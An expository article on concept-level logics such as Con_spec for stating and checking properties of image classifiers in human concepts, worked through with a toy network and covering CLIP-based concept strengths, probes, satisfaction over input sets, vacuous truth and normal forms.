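# Concept-level logics for neural network representations

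## Classifiers, concepts and the idea of a preimage

A concept-level logic is a formal language for stating properties of a neural network in terms of things people recognise, such as wheels, ears or fur. A typical statement is "if the network predicts truck, then it represents wheels more strongly than ears". The subject draws on formal verification, in which researchers try to prove that a system meets a stated requirement, and on interpretability, the study of what the numbers inside a network stand for. Its central example is Con_spec, a language for image classifiers. Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues designed it in *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models* (2024) so that developers could write requirements in everyday concepts and a computer could check them.

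### The encoder and the head

An image classifier is a function that takes the pixel values of an image and returns one score for each class on a fixed list. The class with the highest score is the prediction. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels amounts to 150,528 numbers. The network processes them in layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another, so we can split the network between any two consecutive layers. The part before the split is the encoder and the part after it is the head. The vector that passes from the encoder to the head is the embedding of the input, and the space of all such vectors is the embedding space. For a classifier f and an input x, f(x) = f_head(f_enc(x)).

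Mangal and colleagues study a ResNet18 classifier whose embeddings consist of 512 numbers. Its head is a single linear layer, so each of the ten class scores is a weighted sum of those numbers plus a constant. Outside Con_spec, *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues, 2026) uses the same split between embedding and head to describe a wide range of explanation methods in one notation, where a concept is a function on inputs whose value comes from the internal vector.

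A toy network has the same parts. Its inputs are triples of real numbers (a, b, c), which stand in for images. The encoder drops the third number, so the embedding is (a, b). The head gives truck the score a + 0.5 and cat the score b. For the input (2, 1, 0), the embedding is (2, 1), truck scores 2.5 and cat scores 1, so the network predicts truck.

### Why pixels are the wrong vocabulary

To verify a network, someone must first specify what it should do. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, points out that this is difficult for a classifier of animals. The classifier is presumably correct when it labels dogs as dogs and cats as cats, but a precise mathematical condition for a picture to show a dog is extremely hard to write, and anyone who had one would probably not need the network. Wheels are just as hard to specify. A wheel can be anywhere in the frame, large or small,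 or half hidden behind a kerb, and a formula over pixel values that was true for exactly the images with wheels would itself be a wheel detector.

Verification researchers have mostly worked with properties that avoid the problem. The standard one is robustness, which requires every image within a small distance of a given image to produce nearly the same output. Defining it requires only a distance between lists of numbers. Even so, Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) report in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* that writing this one-line condition pixel by pixel takes a couple of thousand lines in VNN-LIB, the usual format for verification queries, which has no way to treat an image as a single object.

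Richer requirements are easy to write when the inputs already mean something. ACAS Xu, a benchmark network for avoiding aircraft collisions, takes five measurements, including the distance to an intruding aircraft and the speeds of both aircraft. One requirement is that the network must not advise "clear of conflict" when the intruder is directly ahead and approaching, and engineers can translate that into intervals on the five numbers. Nobody can translate "has wheels" into intervals on 150,528 pixel values. Cordeiro and colleagues call this mismatch between meaningful terms and raw vectors the embedding gap, using "embedding" for the vector that enters the network rather than an internal one. *RBT4DNN* (2025), a study of testing networks against requirements, also finds that formal languages over raw inputs are difficult to use for high-level features, and takes up an earlier call to lift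 requirements into a "semantic feature space". Con_spec and related logics look for such a space among the network's internal embeddings.

### Concepts as directions

This only works if the embeddings have some structure that corresponds to concepts. The usual assumption is the linear representation hypothesis. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) traces its current popularity to a 2022 formulation by Elhage and colleagues, in which networks represent features of their inputs as directions in the space of internal vectors. The further an embedding extends along a concept's direction, the more strongly the concept is present. In the toy network, wheels is the direction (1, 0) and ears is the direction (0, 1), so the first coordinate of an embedding measures wheels and the second measures ears. The best-known illustration comes from word vectors, where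 the difference between "king" and "queen" is roughly the difference between "man" and "woman", as if one gender direction ran through the whole space.

How well the hypothesis holds depends on the concept. Lee and colleagues describe a network trained on records of the board game Othello. When researchers trained a linear probe (a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of the internal numbers) to tell black stones from white ones, it reached only 62 to 75% accuracy. When they trained it to tell "my stone" from "your stone" instead, accuracy rose to 99%. The network represented the concept, but under a different description from the one people would first try. Other concepts do not lie along a line. For example, some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. Such cases refute the strong version of the hypothesis, that every feature is a direction. The weak version, that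 some features are directions, survives, but partly because so little could count against it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) treats the hypothesis as a useful approximation that holds in some settings, which seems about right.

"Linear" can also mean more than one thing, and *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) distinguishes two meanings. In many modern models, a flat boundary separates the embeddings of images that have a concept from those of images that lack it. That boundary is enough to measure the concept. Editing also requires one consistent direction along which an analyst could push any embedding to add the concept, and the boundary does not guarantee that such a direction exists.

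To measure how far an embedding points in a concept's direction, Con_spec's designers use cosine similarity. For two non-zero vectors u and v it is

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖),

where u · v is the sum of the products of matching coordinates and ‖u‖ is the length of u. The value runs from −1 for opposite directions, through 0 for perpendicular ones, to 1 for the same direction. The toy embedding (2, 1) has length √5, so its cosine with wheels is 2/√5, about 0.89, and its cosine with ears is 1/√5, about 0.45. Doubling the embedding to (4, 2) changes neither number. And because both cosines divide by the same embedding length, wheels comes out stronger than ears in the toy network exactly when a is greater than b.

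### Images and captions in one space

In a toy network we can declare that (1, 0) means wheels, but in a real one we have to find the direction, and the older methods need images that people have labelled for the concept. CLIP, a model from OpenAI, offers a way to start from words instead. It has an image encoder and a text encoder, which output vectors in the same space. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained the two encoders on 400 million images with accompanying text from the internet. Each training step takes a batch of N images and their N texts, and adjusts both encoders to raise the cosine similarity of the N true pairs and lower that of the N² − N mismatched pairs. The batches held 32,768 true pairs, so each step involved about a billion pairings.

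CLIP can classify images into categories it wasn't specifically trained to recognise. The user writes a caption for each class, such as "an image of a truck", and picks the class whose caption embedding has the highest cosine similarity with the image embedding. With this method, Radford and colleagues matched the original ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, without using any of ImageNet's 1.28 million training examples. Mangal and colleagues apply the same procedure to captions about concepts, such as wheels or metallic objects. The text encoder then supplies a direction for each concept, so nobody has to label images for it.

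Chowers, Barzelay and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?*, show that CLIP's images and captions occupy separate regions of the shared space. This happens because the training objective is almost satisfied once every image is closer to its own caption than to any other, even if the two remain far apart. *Closing the Modality Gap Aligns Group-Wise Semantics* (2026) likewise observes that true pairs have higher cosine similarity than false ones but fall well short of 1. A low cosine between a photograph of a truck and a caption about wheels is therefore poor evidence that the photograph shows no wheels.

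Comparisons are more reliable. If all captions share the same offset from the images, that offset adds an equal amount to an image's dot product with each caption, so it cancels when two captions are compared on the same image. This favours a logic whose basic statement is "wheels is stronger than ears" over one that needs an absolute threshold for wheels. Comparisons can still depend on how the captions are worded, though. Chowers and colleagues give an example in which CLIP's answer switches from dog to frog when "a photo of a" becomes "photograph of the", and changing the caption template can reduce such models' accuracy by more than 6%.

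### What a logic supplies

A logic uses formulas and interpretations to turn the numbers that directions and cosines give into statements that are true or false. A formula is a string of symbols put together according to fixed rules. An interpretation, as the encyclopedia article *Model Theory* defines it, is enough information about some context to make a sentence either true or false there. For example, the formula x ≤ 0.2 · y, from Bollig's lecture notes, has no truth value on its own. It is true under an interpretation that sets x to 1 and y to 10, since 1 is at most 2, and false if y is 3 instead, since 1 is more than 0.6.

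For Con_spec, an interpretation consists of a classifier, an input and a representation map. The map assigns each concept and input a number for the concept's strength. The formula wheels > ears is true when the map gives wheels the larger number. With cosine similarity as the map, the formula is true in the toy network at (2, 1, 0), where the number is 0.89 for wheels and 0.45 for ears. Other formulas concern the predicted class, and connectives such as "and", "or" and "not" combine these formulas into longer ones.

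The interpretation determines what "wheels" means in a formula, and an interpretation can be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model Theory* uses the term "unintended model" for a misinterpretation that happens to make a sentence true. If the direction labelled "wheels" actually represents asphalt, wheels > ears may well be true of every truck photograph, but with "wheels" meaning asphalt.

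### Image, preimage and fibre

In the toy network, (2, 1, 0) and (2, 1, 5) are different inputs with the same embedding, (2, 1). The image of a set of inputs is the set of their embeddings. The preimage of a set of embeddings is the set of all inputs whose embeddings are in that set. The preimage of a single embedding is called a fibre. The fibre over (2, 1) consists of every triple (2, 1, c), including the two inputs above. Every input belongs to exactly one fibre, the one over its embedding.

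The head receives only the embedding, so it gives every member of a fibre the same scores, here 2.5 for truck and 1 for cat. If the concept strengths are also computed from the embedding alone, they are the same across the fibre, and wheels > ears is either true for every member or false for every member. Mangal and colleagues use this fact in their theorem, which lets a proof about embeddings count as a proof about inputs.

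Mapping a set of inputs to embeddings and then taking the preimage keeps every original input but can add many others. For example, the image of the set containing only (2, 1, 0) is the set containing only (2, 1). The preimage of that image is the whole fibre over (2, 1), which also contains (2, 1, 5) and infinitely many other triples.

Real encoders also have such fibres. A standard theorem of topology rules out any continuous one-to-one map from a space of 150,528 dimensions into one of 512, so if pixel values can vary continuously, some different images must share an embedding exactly. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) showed approximately what such inputs might look like. They started from random noise and adjusted it step by step, with the network held fixed, until the network's activations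 at a chosen stage nearly matched those for a natural image. They call the results model metamers. Because the match is approximate, model metamers are near a fibre rather than in it.

When the researchers matched a late stage, many of the results still resembled noise. People asked to sort them into 16 categories did little better than chance, while the networks classified them the same way as the original photographs. The pattern held for all ten standard vision networks in the experiments, and *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) confirms it for a set of models that includes a vision transformer, a newer design. In a concept-level logic whose strengths come from a late embedding, a formula describes what the encoder has kept. If wheels > ears is true by a clear margin at a truck photograph, it will therefore also be true at a patch of noise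 with almost the same embedding, even though a person would see no wheels in the noise.

### Two questions

People write such formulas, first, to find out whether a network obeys a rule stated in concepts, such as "if truck, then wheels more than ears." The toy network obeys this rule at (2, 1, 0), and therefore on the whole fibre of that input, but a developer would want to know whether it holds for every input in some larger set.

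They also want to know what a decision depends on. Mangal and colleagues describe statements like wheels > ears as "formal explanations" of a truck prediction, which suggests that answering the first question partly answers the second. The toy network gives a reason for caution, because wheels > ears can be true whether or not the decision depends on ears. At (2, 1, 0), no change in c can affect the prediction, but raising b from 1 to 3 lifts the cat score above the truck score and changes the prediction to cat, so the decision depends on ears as well as wheels. Fixing the cat score at 0 makes the head ignore ears and removes that dependence. The network still predicts truck at (2, 1, 0), and wheels > ears is still true there.

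## When a concept counts as present in a representation

Formulas such as wheels > ears are called strength predicates, and the representation map supplies the numbers they compare. It gives each concept a function from inputs to real numbers, written rep(con), and con1 > con2 is true at an input x when

rep(con1)(x) > rep(con2)(x),

and false otherwise. The inequality is strict, so a tie makes both wheels > ears and ears > wheels false. Mangal and colleagues leave the choice of map open and would even allow a separate neural network for each concept. They do want the strengths to agree with human judgement, and they want a map that a solver can handle as a set of constraints.

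For a single input, the strength predicates rank the concepts. *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)* (Hu, Gopinath and colleagues, 2025) evaluates all 18 × 18 = 324 ordered pairs of 18 concepts. For any one image, the order of the concepts from strongest to weakest determines all 324 results. But the ranking does not include a threshold below which concepts are absent.

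### Strength from captions

Con_spec's simplest map uses CLIP alone. For the concept metallic, Mangal and colleagues insert the word into about seventy caption templates, such as "a blurry photo of a ..." and "a photo containing a ... object". CLIP's text encoder turns each caption into a vector, and the mean of these vectors is the concept vector q. With g_img for CLIP's image encoder, the strength of a concept in an image x is

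rep(con)(x) = cos(g_img(x), q_con).

Averaging makes the result depend less on any one wording. The templates are filled in mechanically, so some captions, like "a cartoon metallic", are ungrammatical.

This map measures what CLIP represents and does not involve the classifier under test. If it were used in "if the network predicts truck, then wheels > ears", the first half of the statement would be about the classifier and the second half about CLIP. Proving the statement would also require reasoning about both networks in full. Mangal and colleagues therefore use this map only to analyse CLIP itself.

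In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) adjust the cosine to reduce the gap between CLIP's image and caption embeddings. They subtract the dataset's average image embedding from each image embedding, and the average embedding of about 13,000 common caption words from each concept vector. Concept strengths can then be positive or negative, and one of their explanations of a ship prediction combines a positive strength for "bay" with a negative strength for "countryside".

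Centring can also reverse a comparison. If the average embedding in the toy network is (3, 0), the embedding (2, 1) becomes (−1, 1). Wheels > ears was true before centring, but now ears is stronger than wheels. Centred strengths measure differences from the average, and this image has less of wheels and more of ears than the average image. The truth of a formula can then depend on which dataset is used to compute the average.

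### Aligning a classifier with CLIP

To measure concepts in the classifier's own embeddings, Mangal and colleagues use an alignment map, which turns an embedding z into a vector in CLIP's space:

r_map(z) = Mz + d,

where M is a matrix and d a vector. They pass a set D of training images through both encoders and choose M and d to minimise the average squared error,

(1/|D|) Σ ‖M f_enc(x) + d − g_img(x)‖², summed over the images x in D.

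This step needs no image labels. Each coordinate of CLIP's embedding gives a separate linear regression on the classifier's coordinates. Both representations have 512 coordinates, so the map has 512 × 512 + 512 = 262,656 parameters. Mangal and colleagues fit them on RIVAL10, a collection of about 26,000 photographs in ten classes, with 21,000 for training. The strength of a concept is then cos(M f_enc(x) + d, q_con).

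Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues (2023) introduced the method in *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment*. They allow only affine maps (a matrix plus an offset) because a more flexible map might change the meaning of the embeddings it translates. They also tried the opposite direction, moving the caption vectors into the classifier's space, and found it less effective. The explanation method in *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) uses the same objective.

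If r_map(f_enc(x)) equals g_img(x) for every image, the CLIP-only map and the aligned map give identical strengths. Mangal and colleagues call this faithful alignment. It is demanding because the alignment map gives every image in a fibre the same output. If CLIP distinguishes two of those images, no map, linear or nonlinear, can match CLIP on both.

Some mismatch with CLIP is desirable, because a concept that the classifier has discarded should come out weak even when CLIP detects it in the image. But least squares does not guarantee this. If an encoder records that an image probably shows a truck but keeps no other information about wheels, the regression can still predict CLIP's wheels component from the evidence for a truck, because trucks in the training images have wheels. Wheels would then come out strong even though the classifier has no separate representation of them.

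### Probes and half-spaces

The older way to measure a concept starts from example images. To find a direction for stripes, the recipe in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) is to collect photographs of striped objects and a set of random photographs, pass both through the encoder, and train a linear classifier to separate the two groups of embeddings. Training produces a vector w, called a concept activation vector, and usually a number b. The concept counts as present in an embedding z when

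w · z + b > 0.

Some versions, including the one in *Concept Boundary Vectors* (2024), use a sigmoid function to map the score to a value between 0 and 1, with 0.5 as the threshold. This gives the same boundary as a threshold of 0 on the raw score, because the sigmoid of 0 is 0.5. The boundary is flat and divides the embedding space in two, so the concept is a half-space, and a representation has the concept exactly when it lies in that half-space.

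*Enabling Verification of Deep Neural Networks in Perception Tasks Using Fuzzy Logic* (Schwalbe, Wirth and Schmid, 2022) attaches such probes to object detectors. Its predicates apply to positions in an image, for example "this pixel belongs to an eye", and are used to check rules such as "heads and limbs belong to a person". The Boolean version thresholds each output at 0.5, and the paper also studies graded truth values.

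Dankworth and Schwalbe (2025), in *Attack logics, not outputs*, use probes to detect the concepts in rules such as "red and octagonal implies stop sign". They object that Con_spec reads every concept from one layer, although simple visual concepts may be clearest in earlier layers and fade later. They also doubt that CLIP's captions distinguish similar terms such as "circle" and "octagon". Probes can be trained on any layer with images of the exact shape, but someone has to label those images.

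The boundary also depends on the examples. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) notes that the probe varies with the random negative images and with chance in training. In the analysis of *Concept activation vectors* (2025), the best threshold is where the score distributions for images with and without the concept cross. That point moves when the images without the concept change. A wheels probe trained against animals may well have a different boundary from one trained against boats.

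### Specification networks

Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, train a second network to detect the concept from the pixels and use its output as the predicate. They call it a specification network. Their language, NESAL (Neuro-Symbolic Assertion Language), has formulas with three parts: a condition on the inputs, a list of networks to run, and a condition on the results. For a steering network f and a stop-sign detector g, one formula is

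{x₁ = x₂}  y₁ ← f(x₁) ∧ y₂ ← g(x₂)  {y₂ = yes → y₁ = decelerate}.

The formula requires f to output "decelerate" whenever both networks receive the same image and g outputs "yes". The second network can also be an autoencoder, which learns to reproduce its input. A small reproduction error suggests that an image resembles the training data, so a formula can use the size of this error to exclude meaningless inputs.

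Any error in the detector becomes an error in the specification. Xie and colleagues advise training the detector on different data than the network under test, and preferably with a different architecture, to avoid systematic errors. They suggest that regulators might one day publish reference detectors.

The solver has to encode both networks completely, and the networks in the experiments were tiny. For traffic signs, the images were 16 by 16 pixels, the classifier had three hidden layers of 12 neurons each, and the detector had three hidden layers of 5. For each of ten signs, the solver proved that the classifier agreed with the detector whenever the detector fired. A detector that never fired would also satisfy this property, so the result needs careful interpretation. For handwritten digits, the solver found counterexamples to the same property in every task except one, where it ran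 out of time.

Because a specification network takes the pixels as input, its output can differ within a fibre. In the toy network, a detector that fires when c > 3 outputs "no" at (2, 1, 0) and "yes" at (2, 1, 5), two inputs that the classifier cannot distinguish. This is useful for checking requirements about the road. If the steering network's encoder does not represent a stop sign that is present, a detector can still expose the failure, whereas the rule "if the embedding represents a stop sign, decelerate" is trivially true because its condition is false. However, a separate detector is unsuitable for finding out what the classifier itself represents.

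Xie and colleagues had to extend their solver's input language because it accepted only one network per query. The first version of the standard VNN-LIB format had the same limit, and engineers worked around it by merging networks into a single file. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) removes this limit. A query can now name several networks and constrain their hidden layers, so the standard format can express both a separate detector and a half-space of embeddings.

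### Thresholds and comparisons

Strength predicates turn out to be half-spaces as well. Let u be the difference between the two concept vectors after scaling each to length 1:

u = q₁/‖q₁‖ − q₂/‖q₂‖.

Under the aligned map, con1 > con2 means that (Mz + d) · u, divided by the length of Mz + d, is greater than 0. As in the toy network, the length drops out, which leaves

(Mᵀu) · z + d · u > 0,

where Mᵀ is the transpose of M. This has the form of a probe with w = Mᵀu and b = d · u. Nobody had to choose the cut-off, because it follows from the captions and the alignment map. A threshold on one cosine, such as "wheels above 0.3", does not simplify in this way. The length stays in the inequality, which is no longer linear and is harder for a solver to handle.

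Comparisons and thresholds can still give quite different answers. Suppose that in the toy network each concept counts as present when its coordinate is above 1.5:

| Embedding | Wheels present | Ears present | wheels > ears |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | yes | no | true |
| (3, 2) | yes | yes | true |
| (1, 0.5) | no | no | true |
| (2, 3) | yes | yes | false |

The comparison is true in the first three rows, where the image has wheels only, both concepts or neither. It is false in the last row, even though wheels are present. A developer who wants to require that trucks have wheels therefore needs a threshold.

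Choosing a threshold is difficult. Moayeri and colleagues use thresholds to search for images that meet several conditions, such as "dog", "on the beach" and "at sunset". They count a concept as present when its similarity to the image is at least three standard deviations above that concept's average, and express "not" by requiring similarity below some threshold. They test each condition separately because CLIP's text encoder often ignores negation. A three-standard-deviation threshold suits searches for rare images. By Cantelli's inequality, at most a tenth of the images in any collection can score that far above the collection's average. If a fifth of the images show wheels, the rule must miss at least half of those.

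Comparing two concepts avoids that choice but requires their scores to be on the same scale. Multiplying a probe's w and b by ten leaves its half-space, and so its classifications, unchanged but makes every score ten times as large. At (3, 2), the probes behind the table score 1.5 for wheels and 0.5 for ears. Multiplying the ears probe by ten raises its score to 5, above the score for wheels. Cosine similarity removes this effect by ignoring the lengths of the concept vectors. A concept whose captions are close to almost every image still has an advantage, which centring the image embeddings is meant to reduce.

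### The derived predicate hasCon

Developers often want to write that an image contains wheels, so Mangal and colleagues build a presence predicate out of comparisons. For a vocabulary of concepts, hasCon(con) is the conjunction of con > conᵢ for every other concept conᵢ. It is true when con comes first in the ranking. With a vocabulary of metallic, wheels and ears, one of their example specifications is

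hasCon(metallic) ∧ hasCon(wheels) ∧ ¬hasCon(ears) ⇒ predict(truck) ∨ predict(car).

Under the literal definition, hasCon(metallic) requires metallic > wheels and hasCon(wheels) requires wheels > metallic, so no input can satisfy both. In ordinary logic, an implication is true if its condition is never met, so every classifier satisfies this specification, whatever labels it assigns.

Mangal and colleagues add that in practice they typically compare a concept only with concepts that are irrelevant to the input. For a photograph of a truck, metallic and wheels are relevant and ears is not. The first two conditions then become metallic > ears and wheels > ears, which can both be true.

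This requires knowing in advance which concepts are irrelevant to the photograph. In the RIVAL10 study, relevance depends on the class: a concept is relevant to trucks if annotators marked it in more than 70% of the training photographs of trucks. To pick the right comparisons for a new photograph, a developer would have to know that it shows a truck, which is what the specification is supposed to establish. hasCon(wheels) also changes meaning from class to class. It consists of 12 comparisons for a truck but 15 for a car, because Hu and colleagues list text, long and tall as relevant to trucks but not to cars.

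Nor does the restriction rescue the example. On a truck photograph, ears is the only irrelevant concept of the three, so hasCon(ears) has nothing left to compare ears with. A conjunction with no parts counts as true, which makes ¬hasCon(ears) false, and the condition fails again. On a cat photograph, metallic and wheels are both irrelevant and must once more beat each other. It is safer to write the comparisons out:

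metallic > ears ∧ wheels > ears ⇒ predict(truck) ∨ predict(car).

This has the same meaning for every image, and a classifier can violate it.

Even with a large vocabulary, hasCon(ears) can be false when ears are present. It means that ears is stronger than every other concept, so its negation means only that some other concept is at least as strong. At (3, 2) in the table, ears are present by the threshold, but hasCon(ears) is false because wheels is stronger. A photograph of a truck with a dog in the cab could be such a case. Conversely, unless there is a tie for strongest, hasCon is true of some concept at every input, even a photograph of a blank wall.

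Whether a concept counts as present also depends on which other concepts are in the vocabulary. At (2, 1), hasCon(wheels) is true when the only concepts are wheels and ears. If a developer adds metallic with the direction (2, 1), metallic has a cosine of 1 and hasCon(wheels) becomes false, although neither the image nor the network has changed. The output of a probe for wheels would stay the same. Comparisons alone therefore cannot express that an image has no ears, so a developer who needs to state this has to set a threshold for ears.

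## Building formulas and evaluating them over a set of inputs

Con_spec has two kinds of atomic formula and three connectives. Mangal and colleagues give this grammar:

E ::= >(x, con1, con2) | predict(x, c) | ¬E | E ∧ E | E ∨ E

Here x is an input, con1 and con2 are concept names, c is a class, and the vertical bars separate the permitted forms. A formula is a strength predicate, a statement about the predicted class, or a longer formula built from shorter ones with "not" (¬), "and" (∧) or "or" (∨). The shorthand forms `wheels > ears` and `predict(truck)` leave out the x.

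### Truth at one input

For a classifier f, an input v and a representation map rep, each form in the grammar has its own truth clause:

- con1 > con2 is true, as before, when rep gives con1 the larger number at v.
- predict(c) is true when argmax(f(v)) = {c}, where argmax(f(v)) is the set of all classes that share the highest score.
- ¬e is true when e is false.
- e₁ ∧ e₂ is true when e₁ and e₂ are both true.
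- e₁ ∨ e₂ is true when at least one of them is true.

Under the clause for predict, a tie for the top score makes predict(c) false for every class c. In the toy network, the input (1, 1.5, 0) gives truck and cat the same score, 1.5. The set of top classes is {truck, cat}, so predict(truck) and predict(cat) are both false. ¬predict(truck) therefore does not imply predict(cat), even with only two classes.

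Bollig instead gives a tie to the class that comes first in the list. d'Avila Garcez and Odense (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Deep Learning Semantics*, read the usual output layer of a classifier as a rule that exactly one class is true. Mangal and colleagues themselves use a looser test when they hand formulas to a solver, counting a class as predicted if no other class scores higher. At ties, the looser test can only add counterexamples to a rule that begins with predict(truck), but it could hide a counterexample to a rule that ends with predict(truck).

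The grammar has no arrow, but e₁ ⇒ e₂ can abbreviate ¬e₁ ∨ e₂. An implication is then false only when e₁ is true and e₂ is false. On the toy network, the rule predict(truck) ⇒ wheels > ears has these values:

| Input | Truck score | Cat score | predict(truck) | wheels > ears | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1, 0) | 2.5 | 1 | true | true | true |
| (1, 1.2, 0) | 1.5 | 1.2 | true | false | false |
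| (1, 3, 0) | 1.5 | 3 | false | false | true |

At (1, 1.2, 0), ears is stronger than wheels, but the network still predicts truck because the head adds 0.5 to the truck score. For non-zero embeddings, the rule fails exactly when a ≤ b < a + 0.5. At (1, 3, 0), ears is stronger by 2, and the rule is true only because the network predicts cat.

### Satisfaction over a scope

A developer usually wants a rule to hold for many inputs. Mangal and colleagues define satisfaction over a scope B as truth at every input in it:

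(f, rep, B) ⊨ e exactly when e is true at x for every x in B.

The scope can be the whole input space, a region of it, or a finite set of test images.

Let B contain just (2, 1, 0) and (1, 1.2, 0), and let φ be the rule predict(truck) ⇒ wheels > ears. B does not satisfy φ, because φ is false at (1, 1.2, 0). B does not satisfy ¬φ either, because φ is true at (2, 1, 0). B does satisfy φ ∨ ¬φ, because either φ or ¬φ must be true at any single input. A set of more than one input can therefore satisfy neither a formula nor its negation, so a counterexample to a rule does not prove that the network violates the rule at every input.

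For the same reason, a scope that satisfies predict(truck) ∨ predict(car) may contain both trucks and cars. "And" is simpler because a scope satisfies e₁ ∧ e₂ exactly when it satisfies both e₁ and e₂.

A finite scope satisfies a formula only if the formula is true at every input, so one failure among 5,000 images means the scope does not satisfy it. Hu and colleagues instead measure the share of inputs in a set at which a strength predicate is true, which they call its satisfaction probability. One failure among 5,000 barely changes this share. For φ over B, the share is one half.

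Mangal and colleagues call Con_spec a first-order language, a term for logics with "for all" and "there exists", but its grammar contains neither. The only "for all" is in the definition of satisfaction, outside the formula. The choice of variables also doesn't affect whether a formula is true, because the truth clauses evaluate every atom at the same input v. Someone could write predict(x, truck) ∧ predict(y, cat) to describe two images, but the formula would require the model to predict both truck and cat for the same image.

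### Vacuous truth

The rule is vacuously true at (1, 3, 0). Its condition is false there, so its conclusion doesn't matter. A rule can also be vacuously true across a whole scope. The network predicts cat at both (1, 3, 0) and (1, 4, 0), so the scope containing these two inputs satisfies both predict(truck) ⇒ wheels > ears and predict(truck) ⇒ ears > wheels.

Verification researchers met this problem long before they studied neural networks. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010) credits Beatty and Bryant with first formally defining it in 1994, under the name antecedent failure. *LASA* (2025), a paper on checking chip designs, gives the example of a system that must eventually grant every request. If the system never receives a request, it meets the requirement trivially. According to *Bounded Loops* (2026), commercial model checkers, which test designs against such requirements,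 now routinely look for such vacuous passes.

A Con_spec rule that begins with predict(truck) passes vacuously if the scope also satisfies ¬predict(truck), which is simple to check. Mangal and colleagues avoid this case in their experiments because they build the scope for each class around images that the network assigns to that class.

*LASA* also gives a broader definition, under which a formula passes vacuously if some part of it has no effect on the result. Over the scope containing (2, 1, 0) and (3, 2, 0), wheels > ears is true everywhere, so the rule would pass with any condition in place of predict(truck). The rule's conclusion, wheels > ears, is informative here, but the rule doesn't distinguish truck predictions from others.

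### From concepts to classes and back

Dankworth and Schwalbe use stop signs to illustrate two kinds of rule. The rule red ∧ octagonal ⇒ stop_sign makes the concepts sufficient for the class, so the network must predict a stop sign whenever it represents both. The rule ¬octagonal ⇒ ¬stop_sign makes a concept necessary for the class, so the network must not predict a stop sign unless it represents an octagon. This second rule is equivalent to stop_sign ⇒ octagonal, so a necessary condition can be written with the class on either side of the arrow. Mangal and colleagues' example hasCon(ears) ⇒ ¬predict(truck) also states a necessary condition for truck, which is that ears is not the strongest concept.

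A rule can hold for a network even when its converse fails. In the toy network, wheels > ears means that a > b, so a + 0.5 > b and the network predicts truck. The rule wheels > ears ⇒ predict(truck) therefore holds over the entire input space. Its converse fails because the network also predicts truck in some cases where ears is slightly stronger than wheels, such as (1, 1.2, 0).

The directions also expose different faults. Dankworth and Schwalbe propose searching for small changes to an image that make a rule false. A changed image breaks the sufficient condition if the model still detects red and an octagon but no longer predicts a stop sign. It breaks the necessary condition if the model still predicts a stop sign but no longer detects an octagon. An ordinary adversarial attack looks only for a change of class, so it would not count the second case as a failure.

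### A normal form for concept rules

Formulas can mix concepts and classes in more complicated ways, but Dankworth and Schwalbe prove that all of them reduce to one pattern. Their lemma starts with two disjoint sets of atoms, one for concepts and one for classes. Every formula over these atoms is equivalent to a conjunction of implications

(α₁ ⇒ β₁) ∧ (α₂ ⇒ β₂) ∧ …,

where each αᵢ joins concept atoms or their negations with "and", and each βᵢ joins class atoms or their negations with "or".

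The proof first puts the formula into conjunctive normal form, in which "and" joins a list of clauses and each clause joins atoms or negated atoms with "or". It then moves the concept atoms of each clause to the left of an arrow and negates them, which is valid because α ⇒ β means ¬α ∨ β.

Take the requirement that either wheels is stronger than ears and the network predicts truck, or wheels is not stronger and it predicts cat. With W for wheels > ears, T for predict(truck) and K for predict(cat), this is

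(W ∧ T) ∨ (¬W ∧ K).

Distributing "or" over "and" gives four clauses. One of them, W ∨ ¬W, is always true and can go. The other three are W ∨ K, ¬W ∨ T and T ∨ K, which become

(¬W ⇒ K) ∧ (W ⇒ T) ∧ (true ⇒ T ∨ K).

The last implication has no concept atoms, so its condition is "true". A clause with no class atoms would get "false" as its conclusion. On the toy network, W ⇒ T holds everywhere, ¬W ⇒ K fails at (1, 1.2, 0), and T ∨ K fails only at ties. The original formula also fails at (1, 1.2, 0), but putting it in normal form shows which implication fails there.

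A scope satisfies a conjunction exactly when it satisfies every part, so a developer can check the implications one at a time, and a counterexample to any of them refutes the whole property. However, expanding a disjunction of n pairs like W ∧ T this way can produce as many as 2ⁿ clauses, or about a million for twenty pairs.

The lemma also assumes that atoms are unrelated symbols, but the truth values of strength predicates depend on one another. No input can make wheels > ears, ears > fur and fur > wheels all true, so an implication whose condition is the conjunction of these three is vacuously true for every network.

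### What Con_spec cannot express

Con_spec formulas cannot compare one input with another. If two scopes satisfy a formula, so does their union, because every input in the union comes from one of them. The property "all inputs in the scope receive the same class" holds for (2, 1, 0) alone and for (1, 3, 0) alone, but not for the two together, so no Con_spec formula can express it.

Boetius and Leue (2023), in *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties*, study requirements of this kind. A hyperproperty relates several runs of the same network, and only a combination of inputs can violate it. Local robustness around a known truck photograph is an ordinary property, which Con_spec can express by taking the nearby images as the scope and predict(truck) as the formula. Global robustness has no fixed photograph with a known class to compare against, so a counterexample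 must be a pair of nearby images that receive different classes. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (2024) makes the same distinction. Boetius and Leue point out that the strict version of global robustness is too strong for any useful classifier, because if every pair of neighbours must share a class, a chain of small steps forces the same class on all inputs. Usable versions have to allow small changes in the scores or make exceptions near decision boundaries.

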